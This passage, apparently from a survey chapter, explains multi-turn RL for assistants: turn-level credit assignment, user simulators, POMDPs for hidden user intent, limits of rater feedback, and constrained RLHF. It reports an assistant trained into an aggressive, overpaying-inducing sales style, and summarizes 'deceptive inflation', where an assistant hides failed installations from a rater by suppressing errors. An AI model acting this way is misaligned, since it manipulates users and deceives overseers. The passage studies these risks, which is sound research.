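| REBEL, last reply only, fresh history | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on conversations the model had produced itself added 2.7 points on average, and training every turn for its long-term effect added another 2.4. REFUEL overtook the much larger Llama only at turns 4 and 5.

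In a second test, the user's questions came from existing datasets and stayed the same whatever the assistant wrote. REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons on one dataset and 79.6% on another, compared with 80.2% and 73.4% for the best alternatives. No reply in this test could draw information out of the user, so some of REFUEL's benefit must come from handling the assistant's own earlier replies well.

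*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the final score among the turns without generating alternative continuations. Its method, ITPO, trains a second language model to predict how well a conversation turned out. The prediction comes from adding up that model's implicit rewards, the same log ratios as in DPO, over all the assistant's tokens. Each turn's reward is its part of that sum. The token rewards fluctuated a lot during training, but their totals for each turn soon stabilized.

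A normalised version turns these totals, R₁ to R_K, into shares of the actual outcome:

share of turn k = exp(R_k / η) / [exp(R₁ / η) + … + exp(R_K / η)]

If three turns have totals of 2, 1 and 0, η is 1 and the outcome is 0.8, the turns receive 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η assigns nearly all of the outcome to the turn with the highest total, and a very large η splits it almost equally.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a 14-billion-parameter one playing the user. Combined with RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE, the normalised version raised accuracy in maths tutoring to 32.5%, from 29.1% when every turn was given the full outcome. It also raised a measure of overlap with a target document from 37.4 to 44.8, and the score for medical diagnosis from 65.1 to 69.2. Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The method's choices matched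 48 of their 64, while random guessing would match about 16.

Dividing a fixed outcome can distort the comparison between short and long conversations. In the RLOO version, each turn gets credit only for its own share. A direct answer that leads to an outcome of 0.6 in one turn receives all 0.6. A question that leads to a perfect outcome of 1 in two turns receives 0.5 under an equal split, so the better opening receives less credit. The second model can correct this by giving the question a larger share, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. This problem affects the PPO version less because that version also counts the rewards of later turns.

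### The cost of waiting for the end

A single score for a five-turn conversation covers five replies and four user messages. REFUEL has to complete two conversations to compare one pair of replies. Human raters would also have much more to read, and the experiments with all three methods used language models or automatic measures instead.

REFUEL also needs the same user to react to two different replies from the same point in a conversation, without remembering the first. Real users can't do this, but a developer can reset a simulated user, so the quality of the training depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real user.

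Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how closely simulated users resemble real ones. They had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same assistant. Their index runs from 0 to 100 and covers how users write, share information, ask for clarification and react to problems, as well as how often the assistant succeeds and how users rate it. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

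The simulators were too easy to work with. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%. Simulators tended to supply details at once, and they often tried another approach where people complained. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Realism is also hard to improve through instructions. In a small trial, a prompt based on these findings lowered one simulator's index from 70.9 to 64.6.

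For the savings question, such habits could distort training in either direction. A simulator that volunteers everything will mention the debt in its first message, which makes asking seem unnecessary. Another may hold the debt back but answer every question patiently, which makes asking seem less of a burden than it is for a person in a hurry. Zhou and colleagues tested simulators for evaluation, so the size of any effect on training is unknown.

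The final score can be wrong too. The tasks' automatic reward depends on whether the database ends up in the expected state. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that received no reward to be successful, and 33% of those that received full reward to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations instead, it overestimated how human the assistant seemed and how willing people would be to use it again. The human participants played roles and came mostly from one English-speaking US population, so other users may differ from simulators in other ways.

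*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, and concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants over several turns. The two findings are compatible, since a simulator may rank assistants correctly while exaggerating how often they succeed. *Sim4IA-Bench* (2025) notes that training and evaluation require different things of a simulator. Training seems harder, because the assistant can adapt to the simulator's peculiarities. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) says that direct comparisons between simulated and human users are scarce.

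Simulators also differ from one another. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, several language models played customers with identical profiles and instructions, and DeepSeek-V3.2 accepted almost no offers from the untrained assistants. Training improved the assistants' results with all six simulators tested, which suggests that they hadn't merely learned what works on one of them, but doesn't show how they would do with people.

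### Rewards for steering the user

A longer horizon can reward the assistant for what a question reveals, but also for changing what the user wants or agrees to. In *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue*, the assistant makes sales calls and receives +1 if the simulated user accepts and −1 otherwise. Training raised the acceptance rate of a 4-billion-parameter model from 20.2% to 46.3% on one task. When the researchers removed the part of the training that uses the final decision and the user's changing willingness, the assistant adopted what they call an "overly aggressive" style, and acceptance was only 38.7%.

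Here aggression reduced sales, so the reward discouraged it, and the simulator also penalised overpromising. Neither safeguard is part of the turn-level MDP. In Car Dealer the reward is the price, so a dealer who talks the customer into overpaying scores higher than one who offers a fair deal.

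## User intent that the model cannot observe

The turn-level MDP models reader B's debt as chance. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) instead includes the debt in the state, although the assistant cannot observe it. This makes it possible to calculate what the assistant would gain by finding out about the debt.

### States, observations and beliefs

A POMDP adds two parts to an MDP: a set of observations, and an observation function O(o | s′, a), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The reward can depend on the hidden state. Since the agent can't see that state, it keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation:

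b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum predicts the new state from the old belief. The factor O then favours states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the user's circumstances u stay the same throughout the conversation, the update is simpler:

b′(u) ∝ P(o | u, h, a) · b(u)

Suppose this time that one in five people who send the savings message are debtors like reader B. The assistant asks when they will need the money. Half of the debtors mention the debt, and everyone else says "not soon". The answer "I owe it next month" raises the belief that the user is a debtor from 20% to 100%. "Not soon" lowers it to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8), or 11%.

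A POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The function that turns a history into a belief is therefore an example of the map φ that Hutter looked for, which sorts histories into states without losing relevant information. With two kinds of user, the belief about which kind is present is a single probability, however long the transcript gets.

### What a question is worth

Suppose a direct "yes" is worth 1 to reader A and −6 to reader B. General caution is worth 0 to both, advice that fits the user's situation is worth 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.2.

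If the assistant believes with probability p that the user is a debtor, a direct answer has an expected value of (1 − p) − 6p, or 1 − 7p, which is positive only when p is below 1/7 (about 14%). At 20%, the expected value is −0.4, so general caution is better.

Now let d be the chance that reader B discloses the debt when asked. If the assistant asks once and then says "yes" to everyone who answers "not soon", the expected value is:

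0.8 × 1 + 0.2d × 1 + 0.2(1 − d) × (−6) − 0.2 = 1.4d − 0.6

| Chance that B discloses the debt | Belief in a debt after "not soon" | Best reply to "not soon" | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Direct answer | 0.8 |
| 75% | 6% | Direct answer | 0.45 |
| 50% | 11% | Direct answer | 0.1 |
| 25% | 16% | General caution | −0.15 |

Asking is better than general caution only if B discloses the debt more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the time. In the last row, "not soon" is such weak evidence that the assistant should still be cautious after hearing it, so most users answer a question that doesn't change the assistant's response.

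Asking can also be a mistake when debtors are rare. If debtors always disclose, asking is worth 0.8 regardless of their share of users, and answering directly is worth more when that share is below about 3%. A second question may help when the first gets a doubtful answer. With d at 50%, asking one more time when a user says "not soon" raises the value from 0.1 to 0.27 if half of the remaining debtors then disclose. That assumption is optimistic, because someone who conceals a debt once will probably do so again. A user who decides what to reveal is more like a second player in a game than a source of noisy observations.

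The POMDP represents this trade-off well, but transcripts don't show how many users have debts or what share of them disclose it, and the model needs both numbers. Suppose 10% of users mention a debt when the assistant asks. Perhaps 10% have debts and all of them disclose, in which case asking is worth 0.8. Perhaps 20% have debts and half disclose, and asking is worth 0.1. Perhaps 40% have debts and a quarter disclose, and asking is worth −0.1, slightly less than general caution. The transcripts look the same in all three cases, so a developer needs outside information, such as a survey of users' finances, to tell them apart.

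The designer also chooses the values. If they set the harm to reader B at −3 instead of −6, answering at once is worth 0.2, which is more than general caution is worth.

### Spoken dialogue systems and their lists of states

Researchers first applied POMDPs to dialogue because speech recognition often made errors. In *Spoken Dialog Management for Robots*, Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) defined the state as the user's intentions, whereas earlier systems had used the system's own state. With equally noisy speech, their POMDP system made fewer mistakes than one based on an MDP, and it adjusted its policy as speech recognition got worse.

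*Partially observable Markov decision processes for spoken dialog systems* (2007) lists three separate methods that developers then had for coping with speech recognition errors: keeping several hypotheses about the conversation in parallel, using the speech recogniser's confidence scores, and automated planning. A POMDP combines all three. The belief holds the hypotheses, the confidence scores inform the observation function, and the planner uses the belief to choose actions.

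In their review *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) write that POMDPs were appealing because they could save developers from writing dialogue rules by hand and made systems more robust to recognition errors. They add, however, that exact models and exact optimisation are computationally intractable. Williams (2010) reports in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* that toy systems had confirmed the benefits of POMDPs, but that applying the method directly ran into problems.

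One problem was the number of states. A savings system that tracks ten ranges for the amount, twelve for the date, five kinds of debt and four goals has 2,400 states, and another field with ten values makes that 24,000. The belief assigns a probability to each state, and the planner must have a good action for every possible belief. Young, Schatzmann and colleagues reduced the work in *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management* by grouping states into partitions and planning in a smaller "summary" space. For example, the savings system could keep one probability for all debts due within a month until the user said something that distinguished between them.

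Even then, somebody had to decide which fields to include. A system with no field for debts can't represent reader B's debt, whatever B says. Language models don't need such a list, because they can respond to any text. If they have beliefs about the user, those beliefs are implicit in the network, and researchers have to test for them indirectly.

### How well language models find out what users want

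In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) test 14 models with simulated users who start out vague. The hidden state includes a fixed, full description of the task and the user's current intent, which gradually moves towards that description. For instance, a shopper who will end up wanting a toy excavator may begin with "I need something to keep him busy". The assistant can talk to the user for up to 15 turns before committing to a task. After each turn, the researchers have it rank 15 candidate tasks in a separate thread that the user can't see.

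When they committed, the models ranked the right task first 22% of the time in online shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in command-line tasks. Random guessing would give about 7%. All 14 models scored between 81% and 88% when the shopping request was complete, so lack of skill at the tasks can't explain the shopping result. GPT-5.4 typically committed within about two turns. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the results may understate what the models can do.

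Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, with five products and simulated users who were more specific from the start. People identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median one. Their lead over the best model is uncertain, since the standard errors are 7 and 6 points. In a more informative follow-up, the models read the conversations that people had conducted instead of their own, and the median rose to 49.5%. The models could work out what users wanted from good answers but didn't ask the questions that would have drawn those answers out, so in POMDP terms their belief updates were better than their policies.

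Other failures occur after the user has said everything. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) describe an intent as a task plus its details. They take a problem with a known answer and construct a conversation that leads up to that problem. Along the way, the user reveals details, changes details or switches to a related task. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the problem came in one message and when it came after six such steps, two of each kind.

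| Task | GPT 5.5, one message | GPT 5.5, six changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80.0 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Web search | 65.0 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 40.0 |
| Software engineering | 86.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 84.0 |

In maths, switching tasks lowered scores the most. GPT 5.5's score fell to 87.5% with two switches alone, compared with 96.0% with two revelations and 97.0% with two changes of detail.

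By the last turn of these conversations, the user has stated every detail, so an ideal reader would have no uncertainty left about the intent. To test how much of the problem came from losing track of that intent, Tack and colleagues restated everything the user currently wanted at every turn of the database task. After task switches, this raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still short of the 80% it reached with a single message. The remaining gap can't come from a wrong belief about what the user wanted, because the correct intent was in the model's context. Tack and colleagues suggest reducing models' attention to unrelated context.

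Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, put more of the blame on hidden intent. They split the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, into two factors:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

The first factor is how well the model carries out an intent I, and the second is its belief that the user has that intent. GPT-5.2 averaged 91% across four kinds of task when it had full instructions, but 48.5% when a simulated user gave the same instructions in pieces. Liu and colleagues argue that larger models and better training alone can't close this gap, because the user's messages leave out information and the model fills it in with what an average user would want.

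That argument would apply to reader B's first message, which gives no sign of the debt, but it fits their experiment less well. They acknowledge that the model usually has the facts it needs, and their remedy relies on this. A second model, the "mediator", rewrites the conversation as one complete request, using general rules learned from a few earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's average to 72.6%, recovering more than half of the loss without asking the user anything. So at least that part of the loss came from how the model read the conversation, and training could plausibly reduce it.

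The failures in these experiments need different fixes. An assistant that never asks reader B about debts needs a better policy for gathering information. If it learns about the debt but still recommends the fund six turns later, it needs to make better use of what it has read. The newest models in these tests are GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the gaps may be smaller for stronger models released since.

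### Training a model to ask

Models seldom ask users what they want without some encouragement. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave smaller open-weight models planning problems in which the user had left out some goals. None of the models asked about the missing goals, but they had little reason to, because the prompt told them to name the goals straight away. When the models were told to ask questions first, results improved in some of the five domains.

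Training can also help. Dai and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward for ranking the right task highly, minus a small penalty for each turn. On shopping, its success rate rose from 15.2% to 23.6%. Its confidence changed more. The share of conversations that ended with the model confident and wrong fell from 53.0% to 18.8%, while the share that ended with it wrong but uncertain rose from 32.0% to 57.5%. This would help in the savings conversation, because an assistant that is uncertain rather than confidently wrong can fall back on general caution, which is worth 0, instead of risking −6.

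In *IntentRL*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to question users before a "deep research" agent spends perhaps half an hour writing a report. Their hidden state is a fixed list of requirements, made up of details they removed from full research requests and preferences they inferred from the rubrics for grading the reports. Training rewarded questions close in meaning to a requirement on the list and penalised repeated or irrelevant ones.

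In tests with a simulated user, 36% of IntentRL's questions matched a hidden requirement, and together they covered 27% of the requirements. For the questions built into OpenAI's research agent, the figures were 11% and 7%. That agent's reports scored 36.6 overall with no questions, 40.3 with its own questions and 44.9 with IntentRL's questions.

IntentRL asked nine questions in these tests, and its reward includes no penalty for taking up the user's time. In the savings example, where each question subtracts 0.2 from the reward, nine questions would subtract 1.8, more than the best advice adds. Nine questions may be reasonable before a long research task, and the method still found 14% of the requirements with only three. The requirements also come partly from the graders' rubrics, so on that benchmark the model learned to ask what a grader would want to know. The difference was much smaller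 on another test, which used profiles of real users. There, the personalisation score was 6.10 with IntentRL's questions and 5.99 with OpenAI's.

### When the conversation forms the intent

A hidden state has a value even when nobody can see it. Reader B's debt has one, but a user's goal may not. Suppose reader C has $20,000 and no plans for it. The assistant asks, "Are you saving for a home?" C hasn't thought about it, but likes the idea and says yes.

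Suppose an assistant asks users whether they want a home, and 30% say yes. Either those users already wanted one, or all the users were undecided and the question led 30% of them to adopt the goal. The POMDP can represent both cases, because its transition function allows an action to change the hidden state from "undecided" to "wants a home". But both models give the same probabilities for the user's next message, so transcripts of this exchange can't show which is right. Asking some users about a home, some about retirement and some an open question would provide evidence. If many users said yes to each specific goal but few mentioned either one when asked the open question, the specific questions would probably be creating goals.

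The distinction affects the reward. In the first model, the assistant deserves credit for discovering what C wanted. In the second, it has helped choose C's goal, and the designer must decide whether a home was a better outcome than whatever C would have settled on alone. The POMDP, like an MDP, takes that decision as given.

Current benchmarks mostly avoid the problem by fixing the answer in advance. In *IntentRL*, the user's intent is complete before the first question. Dai and colleagues let the simulated user's intent develop, but always towards a target that exists from the start. When they replaced the simulated users with people, the assistants succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 42% with simulated users. But the participants were describing tasks they had already completed, so they knew what they wanted. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test vague intentions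 this way.

### Intents missing from the list

Bayes' rule can shift probability only among the possibilities it starts with. Suppose an assistant models only two kinds of user, long-term savers and debtors, and assigns a 20% probability to the user being a debtor. The user, who is looking after money for a sister, writes, "It's not really my money." If the assistant estimates that 1% of savers and 4% of debtors would write this, Bayes' rule correctly raises the probability of a debtor to 50%, even though neither category describes this user.

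Adding "something else" to the list of possible intents helps the assistant detect messages that fit none of the usual cases. But to update its belief about the user's intent, the assistant also needs the probability of each message under "something else", and to act on that belief, it needs a way to judge what advice would suit such a user. Nobody can specify either, because the category is defined only by what it leaves out.

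Luo and colleagues say that a complete set of information can't be defined for open-ended research requests, so they create a list for each training example. Dai and colleagues likewise measure beliefs over 15 candidates that always include the right one. Tack and colleagues describe intents as tasks with slots for details, much as the builders of spoken dialogue systems did. These choices make success easy to score, but they leave out cases where the user wants something the designer never considered.

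In principle, the hidden state could be any description of a user's circumstances. A language model can propose new descriptions during the conversation, such as "this may belong to a relative", and ask about them. The POMDP can represent this, but no designer could assign a starting probability to every description, so the assistant has to rely on probabilities implicit in its training data. Those may fit a typical user better than the person it is talking to.

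### What raters cannot see

Suppose a rater reads a conversation in which the assistant simply tells the user to buy the fund. The rater doesn't know whether the user is A or B either. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse feedback from people who see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater sees observations o, forms a belief B(s | o) about the full sequence of states s, and judges by the average return:

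Ḡ(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) · G(s)

G is the true return. The rater's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with these averages in place of true scores.

If the rater believes that 20% of users are debtors, the direct answer has an average value of −0.4. That average is consistent with values of 1 for reader A and −6 for reader B, but also with 2 and −10, or with −0.4 for both. The rater would make the same choices in each case, although the debt affects the direct answer's value more in the second case than in the original example, and not at all in the third.

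Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs, the data determine the return only up to a constant and a change drawn from a set they call the "ambiguity". This set contains every change that some reward function could produce and that averages to zero under the rater's belief, whatever the rater observes. In their model the AI sees the full state, while here neither the assistant nor the rater knows about the debt. The theorem still applies because it concerns only the rater's choices.

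Conversations in which reader B mentions the debt can supply much of the missing information. A rater who sees the debt followed by a plain "yes" will score that answer −6. If the harm is the same for debtors who stay silent, the same score applies to them and the ambiguity disappears. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the structure of the rewards removes the ambiguity in a similar way. But people who conceal a debt may be in worse trouble than those who mention it, and the extra harm would not show up in comparisons based on transcripts.

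The rater can also be wrong about how many users are debtors. A rater who thinks that only 2% are will value a direct answer at 0.86 and asking at only 0.8, even if every debtor discloses. Training on this rater's choices therefore teaches the assistant to answer at once, which is actually worth −0.4 when 20% of users are debtors.

Different problems arise when the AI knows more than the rater. Lang and colleagues use the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater reads only a log. The assistant can hide a failed installation by suppressing the error messages, which they call "deceptive inflation". It can also prove that an installation worked by filling the log with details the rater would rather not read, which they call "overjustification". They assume that each state always produces the same observation and that the rater's view determines the reward. They then prove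 that if the resulting policy is worse than the true best one, it must show at least one of these behaviours.

In dialogue, saved notes could give the assistant information that the rater lacks. Suppose the assistant has a note from last week that the user owes $20,000, and the rater sees only today's transcript. Telling the user to invest in a fund will look better to the rater than it is. If the note instead says that the user has no debts, asking about them again will look careful to the rater but waste the user's time.

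One remedy is to correct for what the rater can't see. In four small tests where ordinary training failed, Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a simulated rater's exact beliefs, and the algorithm found the best policy in three of the tests. Developers don't know what real raters assume about users' debts, so it may be easier to show raters the missing facts by giving them the assistant's notes or a simulated user's full profile. The scores then reflect what happens to reader B, but the developer still has to decide how many simulated users should be like B.

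People's reactions are also hidden. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2025) studies feedback that depends on a person's internal state, such as confidence or frustration. That state can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the person's earlier internal states, whereas the next state in a POMDP depends only on the current state and action. Adding all the earlier internal states to the hidden state would turn the model into a POMDP, but a much larger one.

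An algorithm can never learn how one internal state leads to the next, since nobody observes those states, but Kausik and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to. It can average the reward over the possible states given the visible history, as the turn-level MDP does with hidden users, without changing any policy's expected reward. For example, if the penalty for asking a question is 0.1 with a patient user and 0.6 with a hurried one, and one user in five is in a hurry, the average penalty is the 0.2 used above. The assistant can plan with that average, and raise it when a message begins "Quick question".

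Kausik and colleagues warn that treating the whole history as the state can be very inefficient. Their algorithms learn the visible transitions separately from the reward, which avoids a term that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Dialogue benefits less from this, because the visible state is itself the transcript. Frequent feedback may help more. Kausik and colleagues compare a learner that receives it to someone opening a combination lock that clicks whenever the digits so far are right. With four digits and ten options for each, the clicks reduce the maximum number of attempts from 10,000 to 40. A user's reaction to each reply could serve as the click, but it may be misleading at first, since reader B may be happy with "yes" until the payment is due.

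## Learning safety constraints from example conversations

A single reward lets an assistant make up for harm with helpfulness. If direct answers please enough users like reader A, the average score can be high even though some users like reader B can't pay what they owe. A constrained MDP separates the two by adding a cost function c(s, a) for harm and a limit H on the expected total cost:

maximise E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ H

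There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

### The price of harm

Suppose one in five people who send the savings message are debtors. Raters give a direct "yes" 5 points for helpfulness and general caution 2 points. The cost is 1 when a debtor invests on the assistant's advice and 0 otherwise, and the average cost may not exceed 0.05, or one user in twenty. Answering everyone directly has an average cost of 0.2, which is over the limit. With only these two replies, the best policy is to give a direct answer to a random quarter of users and general caution to the rest. This policy averages 2.75 points and has an average cost of exactly 0.05.

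Algorithms usually find such policies with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a price for harm:

L(π, λ) = E[return] − λ · (E[total cost] − H)

For any fixed λ, the problem is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. Here a direct answer is worth 5 − 0.2λ and caution is worth 2, so they are equal when λ is 15. Training raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when it is below.

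Asking a question first works better than the lottery. If 80% of debtors then disclose their debt, only 4% of users come to harm, and the assistant can treat everyone the same way. But the limit still applies to an average, so it doesn't protect any particular user. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call this a soft constraint. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, the constraint becomes hard, and the assistant must avoid every harmful action.

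A hard constraint also carries over to new situations differently from a penalty. In an example from the survey, a short route earns 10 points and a longer one earns 9, and experts always take the longer one. Either a ban on the short route or a penalty of 1.5 points would explain their choice. In a new situation where the longer route earns only 8 points, an agent with the penalty takes the short route, which earns 8.5 points after the penalty, while an agent with the ban still takes the longer one.

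### Inferring constraints from experts

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers the cost function from the behaviour of experts who already respect the constraint, so nobody has to specify it by hand. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but a lion is sitting on it, so the expert takes the upper one. An agent trained in a simulator with no lion can still learn to avoid the lower bridge, because the expert gave up reward to avoid it.

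Their algorithm, which they designed for control tasks such as simulated robots, repeats two steps:

1. Train an agent in the simulator to maximise the known reward under the current constraint.
2. Train a classifier to rate the expert's steps as allowed and the agent's steps as less likely to be allowed.

Many constraints can explain the same behaviour, so the algorithm also favours forbidding as little as possible. It relies on three assumptions:

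- **Near-optimal experts.** Experts never break the constraint, and among the permitted paths they are more likely to choose those with higher reward.
- **A known reward.** Without one, the detour over the upper bridge would need no explanation. Some later methods try to learn the reward too.
- **Costs that attach to single steps.** A path is allowed if each of its state-action pairs is allowed. In versions with numerical costs, the costs of the steps add up.

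The assumption about single steps is easy to meet in dialogue. When the state is the whole history, any cost or reward for the finished conversation can be assigned to the last step.

Assuming that the reward is known is a bigger problem. A financial adviser who never recommends index funds may be obeying a rule or may think the funds are unhelpful. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers assume an observable reward because many combinations of reward and constraint fit the same demonstrations. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) still makes this assumption.

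We can also infer less from what experts don't do in dialogue. If skilled drivers never use a road, there is probably something wrong with it, but no expert has ever written most of the replies an assistant could give. The survey describes forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations as a trivial solution, and in conversation doing so would rule out nearly every sentence.

### Safe RLHF and its successors

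Developers can ask people which replies are harmful instead of guessing at experts' reasons. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers mark each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The crowdworkers then ranked pairs of replies twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels.

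Unlike comparisons, the labels show whether a reply is acceptable at all. To use them, Safe RLHF adds a term to the loss for each reply:

−log[1 / (1 + exp(−s · C(x, y)))], where s is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a harmless one

A harmful reply adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is 2 and 2.13 if its cost is −2. So training pushes the costs of harmful replies above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it, which gives the limit a fixed reference point.

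Ideally, every reply would have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, the researchers limited the average cost instead. Safe replies have negative costs, so they can offset harmful ones. For example, nine replies at −2 and one at 8 average −1. The researchers set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and tightened it to −3 in the next two.

After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model, the share of replies that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and evaluators also found the replies more helpful. Adjusting λ during training balanced helpfulness and safety better than any of seven fixed penalties did. Raters also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.00% and 66.53% of the time) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.65%). But a third of the safety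 judgements still conflicted, and the researchers chose the categories and the limit.

Later researchers have kept the two scores but changed how they use them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF can't guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes a version that meets it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) adapts direct preference optimisation to the problem, because training a reward model, a cost model and a language model takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while it generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025)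 extends the approach to models that also process images. Researchers still use the original cost model as a test case, for example in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Safe RLHF covers only single-turn conversations. Two later papers apply constraints to longer ones. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) defines a turn-level constrained MDP with dialogue histories as states, but its costs represent resource limits and company policies. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) defines a safety constraint over full histories but in practice combines helpfulness and safety into one reward. It focuses particularly on turns where the model's safety scores vary widely between sampled conversations.

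### A grid in place of a conversation

Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, aim to learn both the reward and the costs from good and bad examples. In their constrained MDP, the state is the dialogue history, along with any prompts and retrieved documents, and the action is the next token. Leaving out some weights, training maximises:

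Σ over good examples of log P_r − Σ over bad examples of log P_(r−c) − w · Σₖ (E[cost k] − Hₖ)²

P_r gives a conversation a probability that grows exponentially with its total reward, and P_(r−c) does the same with total reward minus total cost. Raising the cost of a bad example makes it less probable under P_(r−c), which improves the objective. The last term, weighted by w, keeps each expected cost near its limit. Because of the square, it also penalises a policy for being safer than the limit requires.

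Their experiment involves no dialogue. An agent reads "You are in room (x, y)" and moves north, south, east or west on a 5×5 grid from one corner to the opposite one. One cell is a danger zone, and after 100 rounds of training the researchers add another. They set the reward in advance, at 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the agent learns only the cost. In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table of 100 numbers, one for each move from each cell, rather than a rule in natural language. Training subtracts half the learned cost from the reward, which is a fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't test a limit either.

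Chua and colleagues compared the learned cost with no cost and with a hand-coded one that marks moves into a danger zone. They also ran all three with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. "Safe success" is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within 50 steps without entering a danger zone. The "violation rate" can exceed 1 because an agent can enter danger zones several times in an episode. The figures are averages over ten trials.

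| Method | Safe success, one danger zone | Violation rate, one danger zone | Safe success, two danger zones | Violation rate, two danger zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned cost | 20.5% | 0.833 | 23.1% | 1.523 |
| No cost | 16.1% | 1.757 | 18.9% | 2.588 |
| Hand-coded cost | 21.4% | 1.102 | 21.2% | 1.860 |
| DistilBERT, learned cost | 20.0% | 0 | 20.0% | 0 |
| DistilBERT, no cost | 29.6% | 1.341 | 28.9% | 2.177 |
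| DistilBERT, hand-coded cost | 90.0% | 0.080 | 90.0% | 0.036 |

In the basic version, the learned cost roughly halved violations when there was one danger zone. Its advantage over the hand-coded cost could be due to chance, since the standard deviations were 0.48 and 0.60. With two danger zones, violations under the learned cost nearly doubled, even though training continued with new examples that accounted for the second zone.

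With DistilBERT, the agent committed no violations, but its success rate averaged only 20%. The standard deviation was 40 percentage points, which is possible only if two of the ten trials succeeded in every episode and the other eight never did. An agent can avoid violations without completing the task, for example by walking into the edge of the grid for 50 steps. DistilBERT succeeded 90% of the time with the hand-coded cost, so the network could learn the task. The learned cost may have discouraged harmless moves as well as dangerous ones. An assistant with the same problem might give every user general warnings.

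### The capital of France

The experiment's labels could explain such a cost. Every step of a good path gets the label 0, and every step of a bad path gets 1, including the harmless steps before the danger zone. For a step that appears in both kinds of path, the best-fitting cost is the share of its appearances in bad paths.

This can work when steps recur often. Moves into the danger zone appear only in bad paths, so their cost approaches 1, while harmless moves also appear in many good paths. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) likewise treats a verdict on a whole path as a noisy label for each step, and reports near-optimal results in control and driving tasks. But Liu and colleagues warn that conflicting labels on shared steps can slow training and cause safe states to be classified as unsafe.

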